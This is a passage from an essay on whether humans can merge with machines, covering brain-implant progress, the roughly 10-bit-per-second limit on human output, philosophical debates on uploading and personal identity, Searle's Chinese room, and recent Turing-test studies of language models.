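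The record has therefore roughly tripled in nine years. If it kept tripling at that pace, it would reach about 120 bits per second in 2045, the year of Kurzweil's Singularity. Two results from so few patients, on different tasks, are weak evidence of a trend, but they don't suggest the gains of many orders of magnitude that Musk has forecast.

Neural signals drift, so the software that interprets them for these devices gradually loses accuracy. Antipov explains that Neuralink trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' recordings to find patterns that stay stable. Some users now need about ten minutes of recalibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

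Speech has come further than cursor control. In October 2026 Neuralink announced that a patient with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, had produced 75 words a minute in the first week after surgery, with 5.8% of the words wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that university teams restored speech earlier. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with 23.8% of them wrong, and a team in San Francisco reached 78. A patient at the University of California, Davis, used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, or about six and a half hours a day. He can work full time, and Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he no longer needs the researchers there to help. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a slower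 system that identifies which keys a person is trying to press. Its faster user typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of them wrong.

Neuralink's rivals are trying different hardware. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026) reports that Precision has combined recordings from 70 patients at twelve medical centres into a single map of the nervous system. Synchron puts its device in a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but gives a weaker signal. Paradromics pushes electrodes into the brain, as Neuralink does. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate above 200 bits per second for the company's device, compared with about 10 for surface electrodes and 1 for devices in blood vessels. The result is preclinical, so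 it shows how much information the device can carry, not what a patient can do with it.

Other companies want to avoid surgery. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound. Altman's Merge Labs says it also hopes to use ultrasound, with molecules in place of electrodes. Meta AI's *From Brain Waves to Words* presents a system that turns brain activity into text without an implant. Kurzweil now advises Subsense, a company that wants people to inhale nanoparticles that a magnetic cap would then control. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense is still experimenting on mice and that the cap it showed visitors did not work. None of these methods is close to the nanobots that Kurzweil expects in the late 2030s.

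### Joining systems that work differently

The American Scholar's reviewer, who feared that joining brains to AI would produce a jumble, thinks hardware and software that mimic the brain might help. But he points out that we have only a vague idea of how human thinking works. His best example of how machine thinking differs from ours comes from Kurzweil's own book. In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue asked for something with 736 elected members from seven parties. Watson correctly named the European Parliament, but its third choice was "universal suffrage", which doesn't have members. Kurzweil concluded that Watson's thinking was "quite alien to our own".

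Watson is old technology, and today's language models would not make that mistake. But Schneider expects the difference to last. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with Horgan, she predicted that the first machines with general intelligence would do many tasks in ways we do not, just as AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players with moves that surprised them. She calls such machines "savant systems" because they would be far better than us at some things and oddly deficient at others.

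Brains and machines can work together despite being very different, because at least one of them can adapt to the other. A cochlear implant uses at most about two dozen electrodes to send signals to a nerve with some 30,000 fibres. Many recipients hear only buzzes or squeaks at first, but over the following months their brains learn to hear speech in them. With Neuralink's implant, software does most of the learning, by finding which patterns of brain activity go with which movements. Difference can even be a reason to merge, since a machine that thought exactly as we do would add little.

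The worry is stronger for thoughts than for words or movements. To train a speech decoder, researchers ask a patient to attempt a known sentence and match the brain activity to it. They have no known answer to match for a half-formed idea about a friend, or for a hunch that a proof is going wrong. Thoughts are also spread widely across the brain, and Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is developing an ultrasound scanner that would cover far more, but it tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural firing by seconds.

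Benjamin Rapoport, a founder of Precision Neuroscience, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data. Nexithon Technologies reports that he considers a whole-brain interface "a data milestone" and disagrees with those who imagined it as a device that records a million neurons at once. His company is therefore building a map from many patients. If he is right, the incompatibility will shrink as recordings accumulate. If thoughts have no common pattern across brains, every user would have to train an interface from scratch, and some thoughts might never get through. Experiments can settle this question, and neither answer gives a reason to think that a merger is incoherent.

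### Ten bits a second

A more serious limit may lie in people themselves. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that typing, moving, perceiving and remembering all run at around 10 bits of information per second, though the senses take in about a billion.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. A very fast typist hits about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between two letters doesn't raise the figure, because the text stays the same.

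By this measure, 75 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and ordinary conversation is about twice that. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second is in the same range. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone with a vast number of Neuralink electrodes might communicate about as fast as someone on the telephone. Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that he wants to merge the smartphone with the brain because having to use an external device slows down our access to AI. But if the brain itself limits the speed, removing the phone will save very little time. At 10 bits per second, a person would need nearly 17 hours to take in a 300-page book, while an ordinary network connection can transmit the same information in less than a thousandth of a second.

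The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski disputed the estimate in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). The figure depends largely on what we count. A tennis player may adjust her balance dozens of times during a single stroke, and counting only whether the ball goes left or right misses those adjustments. But that way of counting is fair when a person wants to tell a machine something or learn something from it, because then only differences that affect the message matter.

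A defender can also accept the figure and deny that it matters much. Ten seconds at 10 bits per second is enough to pick out one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than a million trillion trillion. People might direct very powerful machines through a narrow channel, just as a general can direct an army with a few sentences, if the machines could work out the details. This would be a merger of the fourth kind, in which the human and the machine both last as parts of a whole. The whole would be at least as capable as the machine, because it contains the machine. But the human part would be no faster or cleverer than before, and the person could get much the same result with a keyboard.

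Kurzweil could answer that he wants to do more than speed up the channel, since he expects virtual neurons in remote computers to act as extra layers of the brain. The 10-bit limit applies to what a whole person does, not to what passes between parts of the brain. The two halves of the human brain exchange signals through some 200 million fibres, and a link to a machine on that scale might let a person think with it instead of talking to it. But the link would need about 200,000 times as many connections as the 1,024 electrodes on one of Precision's films, and the biological neurons would still be slow. The extra speed would all come from the artificial part, which would do more and more of the thinking as it grew. Kurzweil accepts this, and predicts that our thinking will be "largely nonbiological". So the closer a merger comes to making us the machines' equals, the closer it comes to replacing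 the brain, which makes it more important to ask whether the person who began the process would still exist at the end.

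## Can a human being become a machine?

According to the third line of the merging objection, a human cannot survive becoming a machine. We can test this claim with an imaginary example from Turner and Schneider. In 2045, a clinic called the Center for Mind Design sells brain enhancements. Human Calculator gives customers the mathematical abilities of a savant, and Zen Garden gives them the meditative states of a Zen master. The clinic also hopes to sell a bundle called Merge, which would gradually augment all of a customer's mental functions and transfer them to the cloud over five years. If the technology works perfectly, does the customer still exist at the end?

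### 545 neurons a second

Turner and Schneider don't explain how Merge works, so suppose it replaces neurons one at a time with artificial ones that do the same job. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so to finish in five years, Merge has to replace roughly 545 every second. It finishes the first 1% of the brain in 18 days. It replaces nearly 16 million neurons during eight hours' sleep, and the customer presumably wakes up feeling much as usual.

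If the customer ceases to exist along the way, it is hard to say when. Perhaps one replacement is fatal, and the person ceases to exist within two milliseconds though only one cell in 86 billion has changed. Perhaps the customer gradually ceases to exist, so that halfway through there is no fact about whether they still exist. Or perhaps they survive the full five years.

Even if no single replacement seems fatal, the whole series might still kill the customer. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough grains does. Nobody can identify the grain whose removal ends the heap, so a critic doesn't have to identify the neuron whose replacement would kill the customer. Whether the customer survives depends on what kind of thing the customer is, and philosophers disagree about that.

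### What is the customer?

Brain-based materialists say that a person is the matter of their brain and body, and that thought cannot move to a different material. If they are right, Merge kills the customer. Turner and Schneider say that at some point too little of the biological brain would remain for the person to survive. That point might not come until well into the third year, since surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove or disconnect half of a patient's brain and the patient survives.

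Animalists say the customer is a living organism. A human organism can stay alive without the parts of the brain needed for thought, as long as the brainstem keeps it breathing. On this view, if the clinic leaves the brainstem alone, the customer is still the patient in the chair after five years, alive but no longer able to think, even though something in the cloud now has their childhood memories.

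For those who believe in souls, whether a person survives becoming a machine depends on whether their soul stays with the new hardware. A soul is presumably either present or absent, so it would be less surprising on this view than on others if replacing a single neuron were fatal. But no instrument detects souls, and it is hard to see what could justify someone in believing that theirs would stay.

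Psychological continuity theorists give the most reason to think a customer could survive Merge. They say that a person lasts as long as an overlapping chain of memories, beliefs and character traits continues. An old woman may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being thirty, and at thirty she remembered being six. Merge could preserve such a chain if the customer remembers each month in the next. However, Merge also augments the mind it transfers, and Turner and Schneider warn that a radical change in memory or personality could break the chain. If this theory is right, small upgrades are safer than large ones.

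The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd hold a narrative view, which adds the condition that a person must hold their life together with a story about it. The customer survives if they can make Merge part of their own story, but it is less clear whether they survive if the software writes that part. Turner and Schneider point out that wearable cameras can already turn someone's days into an edited record, and that a life story written by a device is a biography rather than an autobiography. They leave open whether a person has to be the author of their own story.

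Others, including Hume and many Buddhists, say that there are experiences but no self that has them and lasts from one to the next. On this view, the customer does not survive Merge, but no one survives from one experience to the next in ordinary life either. The third line is then true, but it gives no one a special reason to avoid machines.

Philosophers disagree widely. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34% favoured a psychological view of survival and 17% a biological one. Another 12% thought survival was a further fact, beyond the physical and mental facts. The survey also asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% death. If the third line were true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", philosophers would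 probably not divide so evenly.

### Sending a person by telegraph

Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* (2017) gives the most careful case for the third line. The "central dogma" is the claim that future technology could literally move a person from a human organism into a computer. Uploading usually means scanning the brain and programming a computer with the results. Olson grants, for the sake of argument, that the computer would then support a conscious person who seemed to remember the life of the person scanned, but he denies that they would be the same person.

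One problem with uploading is that a clinic could send the same scan to two computers. Both uploads would resemble the customer equally well and would have been made in the same way, so if either were the customer, both would be. But then the two uploads would be the same person, and they are two separate people. So neither is the customer. Making a single upload involves exactly the same procedure, so it can hardly move the customer into a computer either.

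A common reply is that psychological continuity preserves a person only when it does not branch. This has the odd consequence that a scan could end the customer's existence even if it did no more physical harm than an ordinary MRI. Afterwards two people would continue the customer's mental life, one on the table and one in the computer, so neither would be the customer. Olson adds that Martians might be secretly scanning any of us now. If they were, you could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and the person who finished it would not know.

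Defenders of uploading may answer that in such a case the customer is the person on the table. That is surely right, but it is an awkward answer for them to give. The person on the table has the better claim to be the customer because they have the customer's body, and defenders say that a person can survive without their original body.

Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* shows how this might feel. Schneider discusses it in an excerpt from her book *Artificial You* (2019), published by Nautilus. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies down in the scanner expecting to wake up cured. Instead, a doctor tells him he can come out, and he realises he is still the one with the tumour. The android also remembers lying down. Schneider concludes that sharing someone's mental pattern is not enough to make you that person.

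Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to compare such cases to fission. An embryo that splits into twins is not identical to either twin, but we would not usually say that it has died. Similarly, a person might survive as both successors without being identical to either. With this reply the optimist avoids the contradiction but concedes the third line, since "still be there" meant numerical identity. The optimist then has to argue that we can have something as good as survival without identity, which is a separate question.

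Olson has another puzzle about copying. Suppose that two societies own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question him about his work but thinks he has suffered enough, so it plans to make a replica. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract foreign visitors. Both would program a computer with the same information. If uploading moves people, then there is no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and making a copy of him, yet there obviously should be.

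Olson regards these puzzles as symptoms of a deeper problem. We are material things, and a material thing can replace its matter bit by bit, as we do by eating and breathing, but it cannot lose all its matter at once and continue to exist. Nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph, because a telegraph carries only information, and the same is true of uploading. The problem remains whether we are whole animals or just brains, since uploading leaves the brain behind too.

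This is a strong argument against scanning and sending, but a much weaker one against replacing a brain gradually. Olson admits that the puzzles about copying are hard to reproduce for gradual replacement. He doubts that anyone thinks gradual uploading is possible but instant uploading is not. Chalmers comes close to that view, since he is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading but unsure about instant uploading. Replacing each part while the rest carries on also meets Olson's condition that some of the old matter must always remain for a while.

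### Is a self without its living body incoherent?

The philosopher Robert Hanna makes the stronger claim, in *Turing, Strong AI, and The Fantasy of Transhumanist Spiritualism*, that the idea of a self without its living body is "conceptually empty and incoherent". He argues that the word "myself" picks out an embodied self, whose central features all depend on a particular living animal. He compares transhumanists to Emanuel Swedenborg, the eighteenth-century mystic who said he talked with the souls of the dead. In his view, a program that outlives its body and moves from one server to another is a digital version of such a soul.

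However, Hanna grants that the idea is "minimally logically consistent", so he is not accusing transhumanists of contradicting themselves. He thinks we can know without experiments that such a self is impossible, even though the meanings of the words do not rule it out. He also can't mean that the idea has no content, because an idea without content could be neither consistent nor impossible. His charge amounts to a very strong version of the claim that the prediction is false.

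The charge rests on his thesis that we are essentially embodied, which he defends in other works and assumes here. If it is true, nobody can survive the death of their living body, and the third line follows immediately. But patternists deny this thesis, so they have no reason to accept the argument. The point about "myself" does not help much. Someone who points at a caterpillar and says "this" is referring to a thing that crawls, but the same thing may later fly. Likewise, "myself" may refer to a living body now without settling what that self could become.

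The comparison with ghosts is also misleading, because an upload would run on a physical computer and might have a robot's eyes and hands. It would lack a living body, so Hanna needs to show that a living body is necessary.

### A pattern in a stream

Kurzweil answers these critics with patternism. In a passage from his 2005 book that Schneider quotes, he compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream" when it flows around rocks. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. He says that most of our cells last only weeks, and that even our neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He concludes that he is the pattern formed by the matter in his body, not the matter itself.

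Kurzweil exaggerates the biology, because a neuron keeps its DNA for life, but most of the body's matter does change. Animalists can give him the same answer they can give Moravec, that animals survive the turnover too. Kurzweil has shown that something outlasts the atoms, but he assumes that it is the pattern.

The stream analogy also gives little support to uploading. Suppose engineers built an exact copy of the stream in another country and then drained the original. Nobody would say that the ripple had moved to the other country, because it had lasted by staying behind the same rocks. Kurzweil acknowledges the difficulty in the same book, asking whether he would be the original or the copy if someone copied his pattern.

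Schneider suggests adding to patternism the condition that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time. Jake Sullivan's path leads from the scanner to the colony on the Moon where the company sends its originals. To become the android, he would have to jump from one body to another, so the android is not Jake. Schneider thinks this condition rules out every kind of uploading. But if surgeons replaced neurons one at a time inside the skull, the person's path would stay continuous, so a patternist who accepts her condition could still hope to become a machine.

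Her other argument, which she and Turner also make against comparing minds to programs, is that a program is abstract and a person is not. Olson argues similarly that a person is not a pattern, because people change, for example when they fall asleep, and patterns do not. If we rearrange the chairs in a room from a square into a circle, the room has a new pattern, but the square has not become circular.

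Both arguments work against anyone who says that a person is literally a program or a pattern. The natural reply is that a person is one particular run of a program, which does have a location and does change. But copying the program only starts another run somewhere else. Patternists must therefore say either that a person is an abstract pattern, which can be in two computers at once but cannot think, or that a person is a particular instance of the pattern, which can think but stays where it is when someone copies the pattern.

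The dilemma also applies to a flame, even though a flame is a particular process that appears to travel. Runners pass the Olympic flame from torch to torch, and people call it the same flame although the fuel and the torch are different. Perhaps a person could pass into a computer in a similar way. But a runner can light two torches from one, and then we have to ask again which of them carries the original. With flames we can answer however we like, because the answer makes no difference to a flame.

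### Novels and paintings

The philosopher Mark Walker's bolder solution relies on the distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one type, the letter "a". In *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), Walker accepts that uploading does not preserve the token, this particular person, but argues that it does preserve the type, and that both kinds of identity are important to us. Two uploads of the same customer would then be two tokens of one type, which is no more contradictory than two copies of *Moby-Dick*.

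In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading could preserve people only if they were abstract in this way. In his example, a novelist who wants her book to survive will be satisfied if any copy does, but a painter whose canvas burns gets little comfort from a good photograph of it. So uploading could save us if we are like novels, but not if we are like paintings. Goldwater does not say which we are, though he points out that nearly all the usual theories of personal identity make us like paintings. These include the memory theory, which might have seemed to support uploading.

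He does defend the novel view against some quick objections. One is that abstract things cannot change, and he answers that authors revise books. Another is the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that it is odd to love a type, and he answers that people love symphonies. Parfit's objection looks weak. But Olson could reply to the first answer that a revised book is a different sequence of words under the old title, just as the circle of chairs is a different pattern in the same room.

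Goldwater also suggests that an abstract person could be said to do whatever their physical copy does, much as someone who thinks they are a soul can still say "I run fast". That makes things worse for the customer, because if the physical copy does the thinking, a thinker dies in the clinic while the type carries on elsewhere.

Walker's distinction removes the contradiction from the story of the two uploads. But the third line is about the token, so a defender who argues that the customer is still there because the type survives has changed the meaning of "still there."

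Olson thinks the best defence of uploading comes from a different theory. Some philosophers believe that objects extend through time as well as space, and have a part for each period in which they exist. On this view, two uploads made from one customer were two people all along, who shared a body until the scan, much as two railway lines can share a track before they diverge, so one thing never has to become two.

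This theory is too permissive. It also allows for an object that consists of you until midnight and your laptop afterwards, without anyone scanning anything. Nobody would take comfort in that object's survival. Defenders need to explain why a human stage and a later uploaded stage form a person when the human and the laptop do not. They will say that the upload inherits the human's psychology, but the original question was whether that is enough.

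### One per cent a month

Chalmers offers a more promising route. Suppose that surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work in exactly the same way, so that after 100 months none of the original is left. Call the result after one month Dave₁, after two months Dave₂, and so on. The argument runs:

1. Each Dave is the same person as the Dave of the month before.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave, because identity is transitive.
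3. So Dave₁₀₀ is Dave.

The second step is hard to deny, so critics have to reject the first. Chalmers argues that they must then say that replacing some tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, can kill a person. If they say instead that Dave dies gradually, Chalmers asks why the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is not slowly killing us too.

Animalists have a good answer to this. When we eat, some of the food becomes living tissue, whereas a silicon circuit never becomes part of the organism's life in that way. If a gardener replaces the plants in a lawn with new grass, one at a time, it remains a lawn. If the gardener uses plastic blades instead, the result is artificial turf, even though no single blade makes the difference. A slow change of material can still turn one kind of thing into another, and a thing that is essentially alive would not survive being turned into something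 that isn't.

Chalmers has a second argument that does not rely on the comparison with ordinary turnover. If Dave stays awake and each replacement leaves his consciousness undisturbed, there is one unbroken stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers considers this an extremely strong reason to say that Dave has survived. It is the best argument for his survival, but an animalist can resist it too. A song can pass from one singer to another without missing a note, and an unbroken stream of consciousness might likewise pass from an animal to a machine. Whether it can depends on whether the stream belongs to the animal or makes up the person, which is where the two theories differ.

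Neither side has shown that the other's view is contradictory. Dave can become a machine if psychological continuity is what preserves his identity, but not if being alive is essential to him. The third line is therefore only about as secure as animalism or brain-based materialism.

Chalmers next speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over months, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes, or seconds. It is then hard to see why he would not survive if doctors replaced his brain all at once, by destroying it and starting up an upload. Goldwater has a convincing objection. Replacing the fibres in a sheet of paper is not a slow way of faxing it, because nobody ever receives a fax. In the same way, gradual replacement repairs one brain with new parts, while uploading sends information to a different object. The instant version also lacks the stages in which old and new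 parts work together, so we can't treat it as merely the fastest case of gradual replacement.

Goldwater is right to distinguish a human *turning into* a machine from a human *moving into* one, and the distinction matters for the third line. Olson's telegraph is a powerful objection to moving into a machine. Turning into one requires only that someone can survive a change of parts, and a critic needs a theory such as animalism to rule that out.

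Merge involves both. The artificial neurons that take over are in data centres, not in the customer's head. Goldwater reports Corabi and Schneider's objection that even gradual uploading must include a dramatic moment when the computer assembles its data and the new mind begins. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because the system goes from 100% biological to 99%, and so on. His reply seems right for chips in the skull. It could also be right for remote chips, if a server that constantly exchanges signals with a person's brain can become part of that person.

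But cloud companies routinely move programs between machines and keep backups. When the company first moved a merged customer to new servers, it would send the entire mind as information and leave all the old hardware behind, as in Olson's telegraph example. If a backup also started running, there would be two customers. Even someone who reached the cloud safely by gradual steps would survive that first move only if patternism were true.

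### Uploading without surgery

Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner describe an even slower route in *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), a collection they edited with Inês Hipólito. What they call slow continuous uploading requires neither a scan nor an operation. Suppose Otto, the man whose notebook serves as his memory, uses a smartphone instead. If the phone is part of his mind, then part of his mind is already digital, and it became so gradually, over years of use.

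Clowes and Gärtner think three parts of a person could spread this way. A digital archive of someone's life might hold some of their autobiographical memory. Activity trackers and planning apps might provide some of a person's self-control. A skill can depend so closely on a tool that an architect who loses her design software loses some of her ability to be herself.

In the same book, Schneider and Corabi reply that these devices have very little to do with the brain processes that produce consciousness. A heart-rate app gives the brain a number on a screen, while parts of the brain exchange signals through a vast number of connections. If consciousness depends on those signals, it stays in the brain however many other functions move to devices, and the conscious person dies when the brain does.

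Clowes and Gärtner answer that there may be no conscious core to leave behind. They draw on Daniel Dennett, who argues that consciousness does not come together in any one place in the brain and that the self is like the central character in a story the brain tells. They also cite Thomas Metzinger, who regards the self as a model the brain constructs. If either is right, it is less obvious that something essential stays behind.

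But a system with no centre can still have parts that it cannot do without. A company with no headquarters still closes if all its staff leave and only the filing cabinets remain. After Otto's death, his phone still contains his appointments, but nothing in it anticipates them. The phone would have to take over much more of his thinking before anyone could plausibly say that he lived on in it, and his case would then be like that of Dave's silicon circuits.

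Slow, continuous uploading avoids the objection that uploading involves a sudden jump, but it does not show that the person being uploaded survives. That conclusion also depends on assuming that devices can be parts of a mind and that enough of those parts add up to the person. Clowes and Gärtner leave the question open, saying that the answer may depend on how we understand consciousness and how much of a person we think a digital system can make up.

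### Would the customer still be conscious?

Turner and Schneider distinguish the survival of a person from the survival of consciousness, because each can occur without the other. An animalist will say that a patient in a permanent coma has survived, though the patient has no experiences. An upload might be fully conscious without being the original person. Chalmers makes the same point with an imaginary twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin has exactly the same kinds of experience, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead.

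The case that consciousness would survive gradual replacement resembles the argument about Dave. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which disputes the case, sets it out as an induction. Replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same job makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same. If surgeons repeat this until no neurons remain, the final silicon brain is conscious too. In this form the argument is no better than the one about the heap of sand, because many negligible differences can add up to a large one.

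Chalmers has a better version of the argument. If consciousness did not last, it would either vanish suddenly or fade. He finds it very hard to believe that replacing one tiny component could make it vanish. If it faded, the patient would still behave normally, because the chips send the same signals as the neurons they replaced. Someone whose colour vision had faded to black and white would still sort red apples from green ones and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it implausible that a conscious person could be so badly wrong about their own experience, so he concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout.

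People can be badly wrong about this. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind because of brain damage, yet insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would function perfectly, so the example weakens his argument without refuting it. His argument also applies only to chips that duplicate neurons exactly, which Merge might not manage. The remote neurons would respond late, because a signal takes about five milliseconds to travel through optical fibre to a data centre 500 kilometres away and back, while a synapse passes one on in roughly a millisecond.

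Schneider proposes to settle the question by experiment. In her chip test, doctors replace a part of a patient's brain that contributes to consciousness with a chip, then see whether the patient reports losing anything. Reports that some element of experience had gone would suggest that such chips are not "the right stuff". Patients who needed the implants because of an injury might instead report that lost experiences had returned.

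Either result of the test has another explanation. If the chip reproduces every signal exactly, the patient will report that all is well, whether or not consciousness has faded, because the parts of the brain that produce speech receive the same signals as before. If the patient reports a loss, the chip must be doing something different from the tissue it replaced, so the fault might lie in its design rather than in silicon itself. The test could still be useful to someone considering Merge. If one design after another caused the same loss, customers would have good reason to keep their neurons, even if nobody knew whether a perfect chip would have worked.

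Turner and Schneider acknowledge that the chip test can't establish whether the customer is still there. The customer, an upload and an exact duplicate would all have the same memories, and each would claim to be the original. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival and found them divided over whether a computer emulation of a brain would count as bringing someone back. One respondent observed that if a person had been enthusiastic about surviving in this way, a faithful emulation would express the same enthusiasm whether or not the person had survived.

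## Can a machine become human?

The fourth line of the merging objection is that a machine cannot become human. If "human" means a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, this is true almost by definition, and defenders of merging can accept it. Biologists usually classify organisms at least partly by ancestry, and no computer has human ancestors. A laboratory might one day assemble a human genome from chemicals and grow a child from it, but that child would be human from the start, so no machine would have become human.

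The concession weakens their position only slightly, because "human" must have the same meaning in the second line as in the fourth. The second line would then mean that humans who do not become machines can merge only with machines that join our species, and nobody has given a reason to believe that.

The critic has a stronger case if "human" means a person, since a person must at least be able to think and may also need to have experiences. The remaining sense, an heir of human culture, requires only the right origins and perhaps the right values. Defenders claim that machines can be human in both senses.

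### The man in the room

The best-known argument that a computer could not be a person comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it in "I Married a Computer", his 1999 review of a book by Kurzweil. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an enormous rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the ones it gives as a reply, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program contains only rules for handling symbols, not what the symbols mean.

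In a reply that The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer, Kurzweil says that the man is only the central processor, and that the understanding is spread across the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he writes. Searle answers that if the man can't get from the symbols to their meanings, the whole system can't either, since it contains only more symbols.

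Kurzweil is right that a whole can have abilities that its parts lack, so the man's ignorance does not prove that the system is ignorant. To rule out understanding in the system, Searle has to assume that symbols alone never produce meaning, which is what the story was supposed to show. But the comparison with neurons shows only that parts without understanding can sometimes add up to something that has it, not that this system does. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) attributed the dispute to a clash between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the new sciences of mind.

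Searle also accuses Kurzweil of confusing a simulation with the real thing. Nobody could digest a pizza by putting it into a computer model of a stomach. Kurzweil replies that an artificial stomach could digest one, and that he is predicting "functionally equivalent" brains, not simulations. Searle's answer, the strongest point in the exchange, is that the phrase leaves the function unspecified. His pocket calculator is equivalent to him at producing answers, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while working them out.

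A defender might reply that simulating some processes amounts to carrying them out. A computer that simulates addition produces a real sum, although one that simulates a storm gets nobody wet. Whether a machine can understand by running a program therefore depends on whether understanding is more like addition or more like a storm, and the Chinese room doesn't settle that.

Searle's position is also weaker than the fourth line. He has no objection in principle to artificial hardware that causes consciousness, even with "some chemistry different from neurons". He denies only that a program could cause consciousness by itself. His position therefore leaves open that some other kind of machine could be a person.

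### Unmasking the machine

Kurzweil also made the testable claim that anything that doesn't really understand human language "will quickly be unmasked by a competent interlocutor".

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) supplies the best evidence. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. In total, 126 students and 158 online workers served as interrogators and human witnesses in 1,023 games. In a second experiment, 205 online workers played 396 games of fifteen minutes each. The researchers told some models to play an introverted young person who uses slang. They told others to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background but no character to play. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based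 chatbot from the 1960s.

| Machine | Chosen as the human in 5 minutes | In 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a character | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without one | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without a character | 21% | not tested |

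Kurzweil's claim implies that these models understand language, since ordinary people could not identify them as machines. But the ELIZA result counts against the claim. Hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understands anything, yet after fifteen minutes interrogators picked it over a real person as the human about one time in six. Some chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Kurzweil could answer that those interrogators were not competent, but he would then need a test of competence that doesn't rely only on who guessed right.

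GPT-4.5's 73% is also odd because nothing can be more human than a human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. The human witnesses weren't told to be shy and use slang, and might have done better if they had been. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

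People's ideas about AI can also be out of date. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which has far less text to learn from than English and a spoken form very different from the written one. In 36 games, 17 judges picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. A familiar clue had become misleading, since judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author 23 times and were right only twice. The sample is too small to prove that nobody can tell the difference, because judges who are right about two times in three could also produce these results.

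Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had learned the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen, however, found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to detect a machine. They suggest that such answers are easy to imitate because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

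### Alike on the surface

When people can't tell a machine's answers from a person's, either the answers are the same or the judges have missed a difference. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found a way to distinguish these possibilities. In their experiments, people and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 judges then saw one human answer and one machine answer to the same story.

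On the standard scale of sensitivity, where zero means guessing, people scored only 0.27 when asked to pick the human answer over GPT-5's, and 0.77 when asked to pick the machine's. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on the sensitivity scale, and a statistical model that used only a dozen features of style told the two apart 92.5% of the time. The answers therefore differed in ways that people mostly missed. The difference was also shrinking, since the same statistical method had separated GPT-4's answers from human ones 98.3% of the time. The remaining clues included heavier punctuation and fewer typing errors, which have little to do with what people mean by being human.

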